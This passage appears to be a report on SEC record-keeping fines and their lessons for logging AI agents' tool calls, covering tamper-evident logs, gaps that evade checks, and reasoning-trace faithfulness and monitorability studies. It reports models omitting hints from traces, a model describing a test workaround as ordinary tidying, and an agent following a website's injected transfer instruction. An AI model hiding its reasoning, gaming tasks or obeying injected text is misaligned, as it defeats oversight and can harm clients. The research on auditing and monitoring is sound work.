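Carlton Fields also thinks the fines were too large for the offence. The SEC alleged no fraud, so the lowest tier of statutory penalties should have applied, with a maximum of $111,614 per violation. At that rate, a $125 million fine implies at least 1,120 violations, and the SEC never published such a count.

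The complaint is fair about transparency but weak about the amounts. The SEC hasn't defined what counts as one violation. If every unsaved message counts, the firm that lost 330,000 texts could in theory have owed nearly $37 billion. No firm in that round paid more than $12 million, so this one paid at most about $36 per message. In practice, the statutory maximum hardly constrained the SEC, and negotiation largely determined the size of the fine.

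### Whether investors were better off

The SEC leaders who brought these cases thought their value was obvious. Gurbir Grewal, the head of enforcement, called record-keeping requirements "sacrosanct" in 2022, because investigators need a firm's records to find out what happened. Gary Gensler, the chairman, cited the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 as an example of misconduct over unofficial channels. That scandal came to light eight years before the campaign, so it is a reason for the campaign rather than a result of it.

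Wadhwa made the fullest case for the results in a November 2024 speech, which appears in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Acting Enforcement Chief Speaks on Past Year's Achievements*. He said the fines had revealed how common unrecorded messaging was, and that it had begun long before people started working from home in the pandemic. He considered the best measure of success to be "how it has changed industry behavior". He cited the number of firms improving their procedures and reporting themselves, but gave no figure.

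By a rough count from the SEC's announcements, 36 firms or groups settled in the last three rounds, and seven of them had reported themselves. That is a modest share after almost three years of fines, though the count leaves out any firms that fixed the problem and never had to settle. It also doesn't measure whether staff were sending fewer unrecorded messages. The SEC could have checked this by sampling phones at the same bank before and after its fine, but Wadhwa offered no such comparison.

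Qatalyst is probably the best example of changed behaviour. It searched for off-channel messages in response to the SEC's earlier cases, found some, and reported them. But Grewal noted that the violations had involved senior leaders and had continued after the first fines in 2021.

In his speech, Wadhwa also warned that such effects can fade. The SEC had once brought a similar series of cases against firms that discouraged whistleblowers. Compliance improved for a while, he said, "but then things slipped and we're back here."

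Qatalyst also became the main example for opponents of the fines. Proskauer says the SEC approved the early settlements unanimously, but its two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, began objecting in mid-2024. Uyeda called the penalties "astonishing", given that no investor had been harmed, according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*.

In September, they published a joint statement on Qatalyst. The firm had warned its staff against unapproved channels since 2008, provided recorded texting in 2017 and required company devices in 2020. It had trained its staff every year and disciplined those who broke the rules. The SEC still faulted it for not monitoring enough to ensure that its policies were "always being followed".

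Peirce and Uyeda thought this standard "equates reasonableness with perfection", as Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* quotes them. They saw no "achievable path to compliance". They asked whether the rules should cover the modern equivalent of "oral chatter", and how firms could monitor personal phones without invading their employees' privacy. But according to Morgan Lewis, they acknowledged that proper record-keeping is critical to the SEC's investigations.

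After the change of administration, the SEC went much further than the dissent. In its April 2026 statement, which gave the total of 95 actions, it grouped the off-channel cases with thirteen others about crypto firms and the definition of a securities dealer. It said that together these cases "identified no direct investor harm" and "produced no investor benefit or protection", and it treated them as evidence that the agency had misread the law and wasted its resources.

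The finding of no direct harm proves less than it seems to, because any harm to investors from unrecorded messages would be indirect, through fraud becoming harder to detect. The statement contains no evidence on whether that happened. It also isn't a neutral assessment, since Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, had criticised the campaign before he took office, according to Briz and colleagues.

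Still, the evidence gives the SEC's new leaders some support. The investigations covered messages from bankers, traders and executives at about a hundred firms, and Carlton Fields notes that the resulting cases alleged no fraud or customer harm. If staff had often used private channels to hide fraud, investigators would probably have found some of it. But they were looking for unsaved business messages, not fraud, and the most incriminating messages were also the most likely to be missing from the sample, since Beck and Dickinson report that some employees had set their phones to delete messages automatically.

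*SEC v. Arete*, the suit over texts and an allegedly fraudulent stock offering, shows that unsaved messages can at least be relevant to fraud. The judge found that the texts dealt with "customer solicitations, investments, approvals, and fundraising", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The case doesn't show that saving them would have exposed the alleged fraud earlier.

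The campaign showed that firms had widely ignored the duty, and it very likely made many of them spend more on compliance. The evidence that it protected investors is much weaker. The most useful figure would be the number of fraud investigations that stalled because messages were missing, but neither Wadhwa nor the 2026 statement provides it.

The SEC is now unlikely to bring many more cases about missing messages alone. Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* reports that Peirce described the campaign in 2026 as "an example of what the agency should not be doing on enforcement". But the record rules haven't changed, and FINRA also enforces them. Its focus has not changed, according to Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026), so a broker-dealer that stopped saving texts would still be accountable to FINRA.

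In 2025, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had itself lost nearly a year of Gensler's texts, from the period when he was fining banks for failing to keep their messages. The agency's technology staff had wiped his government phone, and Gensler hadn't hidden the texts on a private app.

### What carries over to AI agents

Staff who take client work to a personal ChatGPT account present much the same problem as staff who send unrecorded texts. Training and signed promises didn't stop bankers from sending those texts, even after the first billion dollars in fines, and they probably won't work better for chatbots. An approved chatbot should help, but Qatalyst had provided recorded texting for years and some of its staff still texted outside it.

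Unapproved chatbot use would probably be harder to detect than unapproved texting. A text message is on at least two phones, so an investigator looking into a client or a rival firm may find the other copy. A chatbot conversation has no human recipient, so unless the employee reuses the answer, the only copies may be in her account and on the AI company's servers. Firms that think they are unlikely to be caught also have less reason to report themselves.

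A regulator would have a harder legal case as well, since it is unsettled whether a prompt is a communication at all.

An agent on the firm's own systems is different because the software that carries out its tool calls can save each one as it happens. The retirement agent has no personal phone, and using the approved channel doesn't inconvenience it. If its log is missing, the most likely explanation is that somebody configured the software badly or signed a contract that didn't require the vendor to keep it.

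The closest parallel is therefore the case of the 1,700 phones, where the firm had bought a reasonable system, an outside company made a mistake and nobody checked. If an update to the vendor's software stopped it from saving tool calls, the agent would keep trading normally and the representative would see the same approval screen as before. A brokerage with 10,000 runs a day that noticed after 60 working days would have lost the tool calls from 600,000 runs, nearly twice the number of texts in the phone case.

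Configuration failures can also lose more of the record than human failures do. Bankers who texted still sent plenty of emails, which their firms kept. A logging fault can remove the record of every run by every agent at once, although the orders would survive in the order system.

Beck and Dickinson's main advice after the phone case was to test the controls, however, and this is much easier with agents. A firm can't ask its bankers to send suspicious texts from their private phones to see whether the archive catches them, but it can send an agent a few dummy requests every morning, at very little cost, and check that the complete logs arrive.

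Peirce and Uyeda's objection is weaker for agents. A regulator can't reasonably expect several thousand employees always to follow a messaging policy, but it can expect software to save a log every time it places an order. It could therefore fairly set a stricter standard for agents' tool calls than it did for texts. It couldn't fairly do so for reasoning traces, because it would be fining firms for not keeping documents that the model provider never gave them.

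Another question is how much of an agent's preliminary reasoning should count as a record. Beck and Dickinson point out that the SEC fined firms over messages leading up to a decision, such as an internal discussion of how much to bid in a deal, even though the firms had probably recorded the decision itself in committee minutes or memoranda. The retirement agent's comparison of $40,000 with $80,000 is the same kind of preliminary work. If two employees had debated those amounts on WhatsApp in 2022, the SEC could have treated their messages as missing records.

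Peirce has said that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do, according to Mondaq. That makes the brokerage answerable for an unsuitable sale, but it leaves unclear which parts of the log the brokerage should keep. A regulator would need to specify what a complete agent log contains, and which parts the vendor has to supply, before fining anyone for a gap. The SEC never agreed on the equivalent for text messages, and its commissioners were still arguing about "oral chatter" after more than $2 billion in fines.

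## Whether agent logs can be made complete and hard to alter

To fine a firm for a gap in an agent log, a regulator would need a way to detect the gap. It would also want to know that nobody had edited the rest of the log. Edits are much easier to detect than gaps, and the SEC has had a rule against edits since 1997.

### What the SEC requires of storage

Until it was amended in 2022, SEC Rule 17a-4(f) required broker-dealers that stored records electronically to use WORM (write once, read many) storage. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2021) explains that the agency originally had optical disks in mind, because data could be burned onto them only once. In 2003 the SEC accepted ordinary disks if built-in hardware and software codes blocked any overwriting, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. It didn't accept systems that merely made tampering less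 likely, for example by limiting access.

Firms built WORM archives solely to satisfy the rule. Their working systems changed with every trade, while the archives held snapshots that were hard to search. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), which adopted the amendments, even SEC staff usually took records from the working systems and asked for the WORM copy only if they suspected alteration.

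SIFMA and other trade groups petitioned the SEC in 2017 to replace the WORM (write once, read many) requirement with a general duty to have appropriate controls, as the CFTC had done for futures firms. The SEC refused because it wanted a "specific and testable outcome", and added the audit-trail alternative instead. A firm can now keep records on a system that allows changes, provided the system logs the date and time of each modification or deletion and can recreate the original. If someone changes a stored order from 800 shares to 80, the firm must still be able to produce the 800-share version. An examiner could test this by having the firm alter a dummy record and then asking for the original.

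If an agent edits a client's record, the SEC's rule requires the audit trail to show what changed and when, but doesn't expressly require it to identify the agent. The first draft of the rule required the trail to name the individual behind every change. A commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process, so the final rule requires a name only "if applicable". The SEC also limited the audit trail to final records that other rules require, so a firm needn't track an agent's successive drafts of a message.

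Both kinds of storage protect a record only once it is in the archive. Suppose the vendor's software sends the day's tool calls to the brokerage at midnight. An engineer could edit one at noon, and the archive would preserve the edited version for three years. The rule requires the system to verify automatically the "completeness and accuracy" of its storage processes. The SEC explains that this means the system must fully capture each record the firm adds to it, so the check can't reveal a record that the firm never added.

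### A chain of fingerprints

Another method, from cryptography, makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a fingerprint of 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

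In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.

A simplified version with three-digit fingerprints is easy to check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds a number from the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value, say 100. The table applies this to three records from the retirement run, assuming the client's risk score was ten years old.

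| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if 2016 becomes 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests the profile for account 451 | 100 × 37 + 451 = 4,151, so **151** | **151** |
| 2. Profile comes back with a risk score from 2016 | 151 × 37 + 2,016 = 7,603, so **603** | 151 × 37 + 2,026 = 7,613, so **613** |
| 3. Agent orders the sale of 800 shares | 603 × 37 + 800 = 23,111, so **111** | 613 × 37 + 800 = 23,481, so **481** |

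After the client complains, someone at the vendor changes 2016 to 2026 to hide the old score. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 613 for the second record, but the log has 603. The forger can overwrite the 603 with 613, but the calculation for the third record then gives 481, which doesn't match its stored fingerprint of 111.

In the toy example, changing 2016 to 3016 would leave all the fingerprints the same, whereas a real hash function would produce different ones.

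A hash chain can show that someone changed a record, but it can't recover the original content. SEC Rule 17a-4(f) requires a firm to be able to produce the original, so the firm would also need a protected copy.

### Keeping the last fingerprint out of reach

The forger can also replace 111 with 481, which makes the chain consistent from end to end. Nobody who has only the log can then tell that it changed. Rebuilding a long chain is also quick. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording and chaining an event took about 48 microseconds on a single computer. A brokerage with 10,000 runs a day and 50 tool calls in each would produce 125 million records in a year of 250 working days. At 48 microseconds per record, whoever controlled the chain could rebuild the whole year in under two hours.

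The usual remedy is anchoring, in which the firm regularly sends its latest fingerprint to an outsider it doesn't control. If the outsider received 111 on the day of the trade, a rebuilt chain that ends in 481 is clearly not the original. The outsider learns almost nothing about the client, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the record behind it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a public blockchain, which anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. They say this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. They think a hash chain in WORM storage is enough for a firm's internal audits, and that a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties with an agreed auditor. A brokerage is closer to this last case, because it already answers to FINRA. Sending FINRA a 32-byte fingerprint each day would do the same job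 as the blockchain, if FINRA were willing to keep it. In Europe, a firm could use an accredited time-stamping service. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging agents' calls, proposes this because EU law then presumes that the stamped data hasn't been altered.

Anchoring protects only the records made before the latest anchor. If a firm anchors its logs only at midnight, each day's records can be rewritten until then.

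Another safeguard is to have somebody else hold a full copy. If the vendor's software sends each tool call to the brokerage as it happens, the vendor can't later change its own copy without creating a mismatch. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires others to trust the operator. Securities rules have moved slightly toward relying on the firm itself. Broker-dealers used to need an outside party who had access to their electronic archive and promised to help regulators get the records. Since the 2022 amendments, one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead.

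In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied a further protection called forward integrity. The logging software seals each record with a secret key, computes the next key from it by a one-way calculation, and destroys the old key. Somebody who breaks in at three o'clock finds only the current key and can't work backwards to forge the seal on a record from two o'clock. A verifier who holds the first key can recompute all the others and check every seal. The method doesn't protect against a vendor that secretly kept the first key, and it can't show that records sealed after a break-in are genuine.

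### Proving one record among a million

To check a single record in a hash chain, an examiner has to repeat the calculation for every later record up to the next anchor, and those records may concern other clients. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software takes the fingerprint of each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until only one is left. The firm only has to anchor this last fingerprint, called the root.

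A tree of eight records has four pairs, then two groups of four, then the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the firm supplies the fingerprints of record 4, of the pair 1 and 2, and of the group 5 to 8. The examiner computes record 3's fingerprint, combines it with the others in the right order, and checks that the result matches the anchored root. She doesn't see the contents of the other seven records.

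Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log of a million records, which the brokerage's tool calls would produce in two days, needs 20 fingerprints because 2^20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes.

These methods are already in use. According to *Right to History* (2026), a public system called Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates that identify websites.

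### What a working recorder costs

The Agent Flight Recorder combines these parts for AI agents. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which safety rules the software checked, who approved, what ran, and what changed as a result. It also records the documents the agent had read, the software versions in use, and any other agent that requested the work. It chains the records, groups them into Merkle trees of 100, and anchors each tree's root.

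Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, once for each type of attack. The table shows the share of attacks they detected as they added each layer.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle trees added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
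| Keep two conflicting versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later record depended on it. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the mathematics practically guarantees them if the software has no bugs and the attacker can't also rewrite the hashes used for comparison.

The full system used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. Anchoring 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The brokerage, with 500,000 tool calls a day, would pay about $2,900 a year on the cheap network. That is less than half the $7,200 estimated earlier for storing the logs, so cost is no greater an obstacle to protecting them than to storing them.

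Structured records are also easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage because the plain log was very basic, but it suggests that an investigator wouldn't need to spend ten hours reading a long run.

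The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that reasoning traces vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log them. The best-protected log available would therefore lack the reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues consider among the most useful items for finding causes.

A log of individual runs also misses the decisions people made beforehand. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were in use that day, which customers had access, and who had approved the release. In many firms, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files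 and software tools. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording it, including any waivers (decisions to skip a normal control), in the same hash chain as the technical events. They have written a small open-source program that does this.

For the retirement client, such a trail might show that a manager approved new guidance the week before, provided someone tested it first, and that no one tested it. The log of her run would contain the new guidance but none of that history. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail shows the order of events but doesn't establish that one caused another.

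### What a perfect chain can't show

Suppose the agent placed three orders that afternoon, two with approval and one without, and logged only the approved two. The log would be the same as if the third order had never been placed, and every fingerprint would check out, so no test of the log alone could reveal the omission. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, that if an agent and the team that runs it write all the records, no amount of signing, chaining or anchoring can establish that the agent followed a policy every time.

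The designers of these systems mostly accept this. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato*, however, promises that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", which is true only of the records that went into the log.

Agent logs are harder to check for gaps and alterations than the logs of most business software, because no other party routinely records what agents do. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. AI models and a panel of people then read the records of test runs. They could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao and colleagues cite a further result from the same research, that a hash chain over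 the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

One way to get a second, independent log is to send every tool call through a gateway, a separate program that keeps its own log and that the agent can't change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine, where it decides whether the agent may act and keeps its audit chain. A gateway records only what passes through it, so the firm also has to make sure that the agent can't bypass it, for example with a web browser or a spare password.

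A firm can also compare the agent's log with records that other systems already keep. There are quite a few of these in the retirement run.

| Step | Who else has a record | What the comparison can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders | The firm's order system, and the firms that executed and settled the trades | Orders through an account the firm doesn't know about |
| Message to the client | The firm's messaging system, and the client | Messages through some other channel |
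| Account lookups | The database's access log, if the firm keeps one | Lookups in a copy of the data held elsewhere |
| Price queries | The market-data supplier | What the agent did with the prices |
| Approval | The firm's sign-in system, if approvals pass through it | Whether the representative read what she approved |
| Reasoning | The model provider, usually for a short time | What it said, if the firm never received readable text |

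The comparison between the agent's log and the order system has to go both ways. An order that appears only in the order system suggests that the log is missing an entry, while one that appears only in the log suggests that the order failed or was invented. Both checks are easy if every tool call carries an identifier that the receiving system also stores. Otherwise, somebody has to match the records by time and amount, which is laborious.

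The model provider's bill is also a second record. If the provider charged for 500,000 calls on a day when the archive received 430,000, some of the log is missing. Comparing the bill with the archive would have revealed the failure imagined earlier, in which a software update stops the vendor from saving tool calls.

Some designs would have the receiving service sign a receipt for each action. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes this but acknowledges that if no receipts arrive, the agent's owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted through a service that doesn't issue them. It also acknowledges that a service could conspire with the agent's operator to issue false receipts. If the overnight agent looked at a risky account and decided to leave it alone, receipts would show at most that it had looked.

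The brokerage is already well placed to check whether the agent's log of orders is complete, because its order system is separate from the vendor's software and Rule 17a-3 requires it to record every order. A regulator that wanted complete agent logs could start by requiring firms to match them against their order records every day. It could not confidently require nearly as much for lookups, or anything for reasoning that never left the provider.

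### Whether the entries were true when written

A hash chain can show that an entry was changed later, but not whether it was accurate when written. If the vendor's software logs a request for 800 shares but sends an order for 80, the log will be wrong from the start and will still pass verification for three years.

Approvals are the most worrying log entries, because the agent's own software often writes them. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve every outside email with an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window, and the mail system shows that it was sent. But the separate server that issues the firm's approvals has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim that the agent followed the policy. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to match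 every such email to an approval.

The representative's click in the retirement run has the same weakness if it happened on the vendor's screen, because the only evidence of it comes from the vendor. The brokerage could fix this by having its own sign-in system issue an approval that names the account, the fund, whether to buy or sell, and the quantity. Its order system would then reject any order that didn't match, such as one to sell 8,000 shares when she had approved 800. The approval would still not show that she understood the trade.

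Zhao and colleagues also consider a case in which an email has no recorded approval, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data. They would call the case undecidable and report the lost log separately, which seems right as a matter of evidence. An undecidable case is less of a problem for a securities regulator than for most auditors, because losing a required record is itself a violation, whatever the agent did.

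### Several firms, and models that no longer run

The retirement run involves one agent, but agents increasingly give work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from the user through the company that deploys the agent to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. Each link may belong to a different organisation. According to the paper's review of 89 sources, few documented deployments reliably make every important action traceable to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and leave it open to challenge afterwards.

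Suppose the brokerage's agent asks a research firm's agent which bond fund suits the client, and the research firm's agent consults a third agent at a ratings company. Each firm's log is complete for its own agent, but none shows why the client ended up in that fund. The Flight Recorder addresses this by storing the fingerprint of the original request in the second agent's log. Ojewale and colleagues similarly propose a signed pointer to an entry in another firm's log, along with a few non-sensitive details. An investigator can then confirm that the two logs describe the same request without either firm opening its whole archive.

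A pointer is useful only while the record it points to exists. If the ratings company deletes its logs after 30 days, the brokerage will have proof that a record existed but no way to read it. The brokerage could require a longer period by contract, but it may not have a contract with the ratings company.

A single firm can have a similar problem if a client complains after the provider has retired the model, because nobody can then rerun the request. The log can include the model's name, but a customer of a hosted model can't check that the name is correct, because only the provider has the model.

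Securities law already deals with a simpler version of this problem. Firms produce reports to detect unusual activity in customer accounts, and they must either keep each report for 18 months or be able to reproduce it. Under FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), a firm that can't reproduce a report because its computer system has changed must give the regulator the settings that produced it. For an agent, the equivalent settings would be the system prompt, the model version and the list of tools.

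The settings would be less useful for an agent, though. The report's settings, such as "flag any account with more than 20 trades a day", show what the old system was set to detect. A system prompt and a model name don't show why the agent sold $80,000. Even if the old model is still available, a second run might sell $40,000, because the same request can produce different answers. So a firm can't promise to reproduce an agent's run later instead of keeping the log, as it can with a report.

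### The state of the standards

No finished standard yet specifies what an agent log should contain. The closest is ISO/IEC 24970, a draft on AI system logging from the two main international standards bodies. It covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events and a model of the information to record. Voting on the draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and Zhao and colleagues report that the text had reached the final-draft stage by late August. One catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a publication date of June 2027. That would be about six months before the EU AI Act's first logging duties begin, leaving little time for any vendor that has to rebuild its software. Europe's standards bodies are also preparing a separate logging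 standard, prEN 18229-1, which was awaiting approval in September.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant drafts, but neither is a logging standard. The July 2026 draft covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it excludes elements such as approval steps, which belong to the software around the model. The August draft covers the evaluation of AI systems.

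A September 2026 working-group draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, covers agents' identity and permissions and requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Under the draft, a user's confirmation in a chat window doesn't by itself count as authorisation. Another IETF draft, which Bindschaedler and colleagues mention, defines a hash-chained format for agent logs. Both drafts are works in progress, and neither is binding.

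Zhao and colleagues found that the September draft's minimum list of seven fields includes the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log of the retirement run could meet that minimum by recording that the agent placed an order, without including the fund or the 800 shares. They also found that none of the drafts they could read requires a second writer, though they hadn't been able to read ISO/IEC 24970. A vendor could follow all the drafts they read and advertise a tamper-proof log while still being the only source for everything in it.

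## Whether a reasoning trace says why the agent acted

A log can be complete and unaltered and still mislead readers about why the agent acted. When a trader texts a colleague, "Get out before the downgrade", an examiner can usually assume that the message shows what he was thinking, because he wrote it at the time and wanted his colleague to understand it. The same assumption may be wrong for an agent's reasoning trace. Even if the trace of the retirement run gives the client's retirement in three years as the reason for the $80,000 sale, the agent may have chosen the sale for a different reason.

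But developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding good final answers, and the models learn to write whatever intermediate text helps them get there, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. This training doesn't reward the text for accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Because it doesn't reward the text for looking respectable either, a trace can contain things that the answer leaves out.

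### Planting a hint

Researchers call a trace faithful if it shows what actually led to the model's answer or action. They can't look up the true cause of an ordinary answer, so they test faithfulness by introducing a known cause.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. A model first answers a multiple-choice question, for example with B. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, Young treats the hint as the cause. A grader checks whether the trace acknowledges the professor's opinion or gives only other reasons for C. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the trace acknowledges the hint.

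Young took the design from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that in that study, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length was no evidence that it included the hint.

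Young's own rates are higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 69.7% overall across 10,276 switched answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his grader applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed between the studies. The rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

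The result also depends on the grader. Young's main grader was another AI model, which judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent a trace to a panel of three AI models only if the search found nothing.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main grader | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
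| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row probably means many traces mentioned the professor but didn't give his opinion as the reason. An examiner who searched a brokerage's traces for a particular word would have the same problem, because a trace can mention a factor and still misstate how much it mattered.

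The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most ordinary. A brokerage agent will rarely come across a stolen answer key, but it will often read last year's recommendation in a client's file or a senior adviser's opinion in the firm's guidance. If Young's pattern holds for brokerage agents, traces most often leave out these influences. But investment decisions differ from exam questions and usually have several causes. The test also counts some coincidences as influence, because a model unsure of its answer might have switched to C anyway.

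These rates give a rough idea of how much an omission proves. Suppose the client's file contained an old recommendation to sell $80,000, and she complains that the agent simply copied it. Before reading the trace, an arbitrator thinks there is a 50% chance that she is right. The trace doesn't mention the old recommendation. If traces mention such an influence 35.5% of the time when it is present, and never cite it when it isn't, the chance that she is right falls only to 39%:

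0.5 × 0.645 / (0.5 × 0.645 + 0.5) = 0.39

With a rate of 79.4%, it would fall to 17%. On the same assumptions, a trace that cited the old recommendation would settle the matter in her favour. The contents of a trace are therefore much better evidence than its omissions, and a firm shouldn't expect to clear itself by showing that the trace mentions no bad motive.

### Why an incomplete trace is still evidence

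Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that traces are incomplete. They still think traces can reveal a lot, partly because models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

To produce each token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers. It can return a result to the first layer only by writing it as text and then reading that text. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can handle must therefore pass through the trace at some point. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text because models first learned to write from human language, but they don't treat that as guaranteed.

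This argument is weaker for the retirement run than for a harder task. A current model can probably work out without writing anything down that an $80,000 sale brings the client to 60% in stocks, so the page or two of comparison might have had little effect on the choice. If the agent had to rebalance forty holdings with different tax consequences, it would be much more likely to need to write out its reasoning.

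Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues list phrases that have appeared in traces of misbehaving models, including "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If a brokerage's agent wrote the second phrase, the tool call would show the transfer and the retrieved page would show the malicious instruction, but only the trace would connect them. Investigators of the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot lacked that kind of evidence.

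Later tests have largely supported this view, at least for the models of 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 simulated settings. In each, a second AI model, the monitor, tried to work out something about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task or used a hint. In almost every setting, the monitor did substantially better with the trace than with only the actions and final output. Longer traces generally helped it more. The main exception was a test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear, in which the traces revealed very little. That fits the low rates Young reported for the professor's opinion.

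OpenAI calls this property monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict facts about the model's behaviour. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind these tests, proposes a monitorability score that depends on both how many runs the monitor catches when the model misbehaved and how many it clears when the model didn't, so a monitor that flags everything doesn't score well.

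*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simpler check, which includes whether a person can read and follow the trace. It distinguishes this from faithfulness. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used a related scale from 0 to 4, where a high score means a trace is readable and seems to contain all the steps needed to reach the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, averaged 3.8 on graduate-level science questions. An examiner would find such traces easy to follow, but a made-up justification can also be clear and complete.

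### What the newest models' traces show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial drop in monitorability from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty traces.

In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of equal length. It persisted in two, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In these tests, OpenAI changed something in the material Astra received, which shifted Astra's answers. The trace still contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". An examiner who read one such trace would find a sensible argument and no sign that anything else had affected the answer. OpenAI could detect the influence only by comparing many runs with and without the change.

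In a set of coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code tidying, whereas the older model more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but an examiner would have to know the task well to notice that the milder description referred to the same conduct.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with the older model, partly because Astra's final answers more often disclosed what had influenced them. Monitors that could read its reasoning traces still did substantially better than those that couldn't. OpenAI expects actions alone to expose many highly destructive acts, but not subtler problems such as deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake. Similarly, at a brokerage, an order to sell 8,000 shares for a client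 who owns 3,200 is plainly wrong even without a trace, but an unsuitable sale of 800 shares isn't obvious from the order alone.

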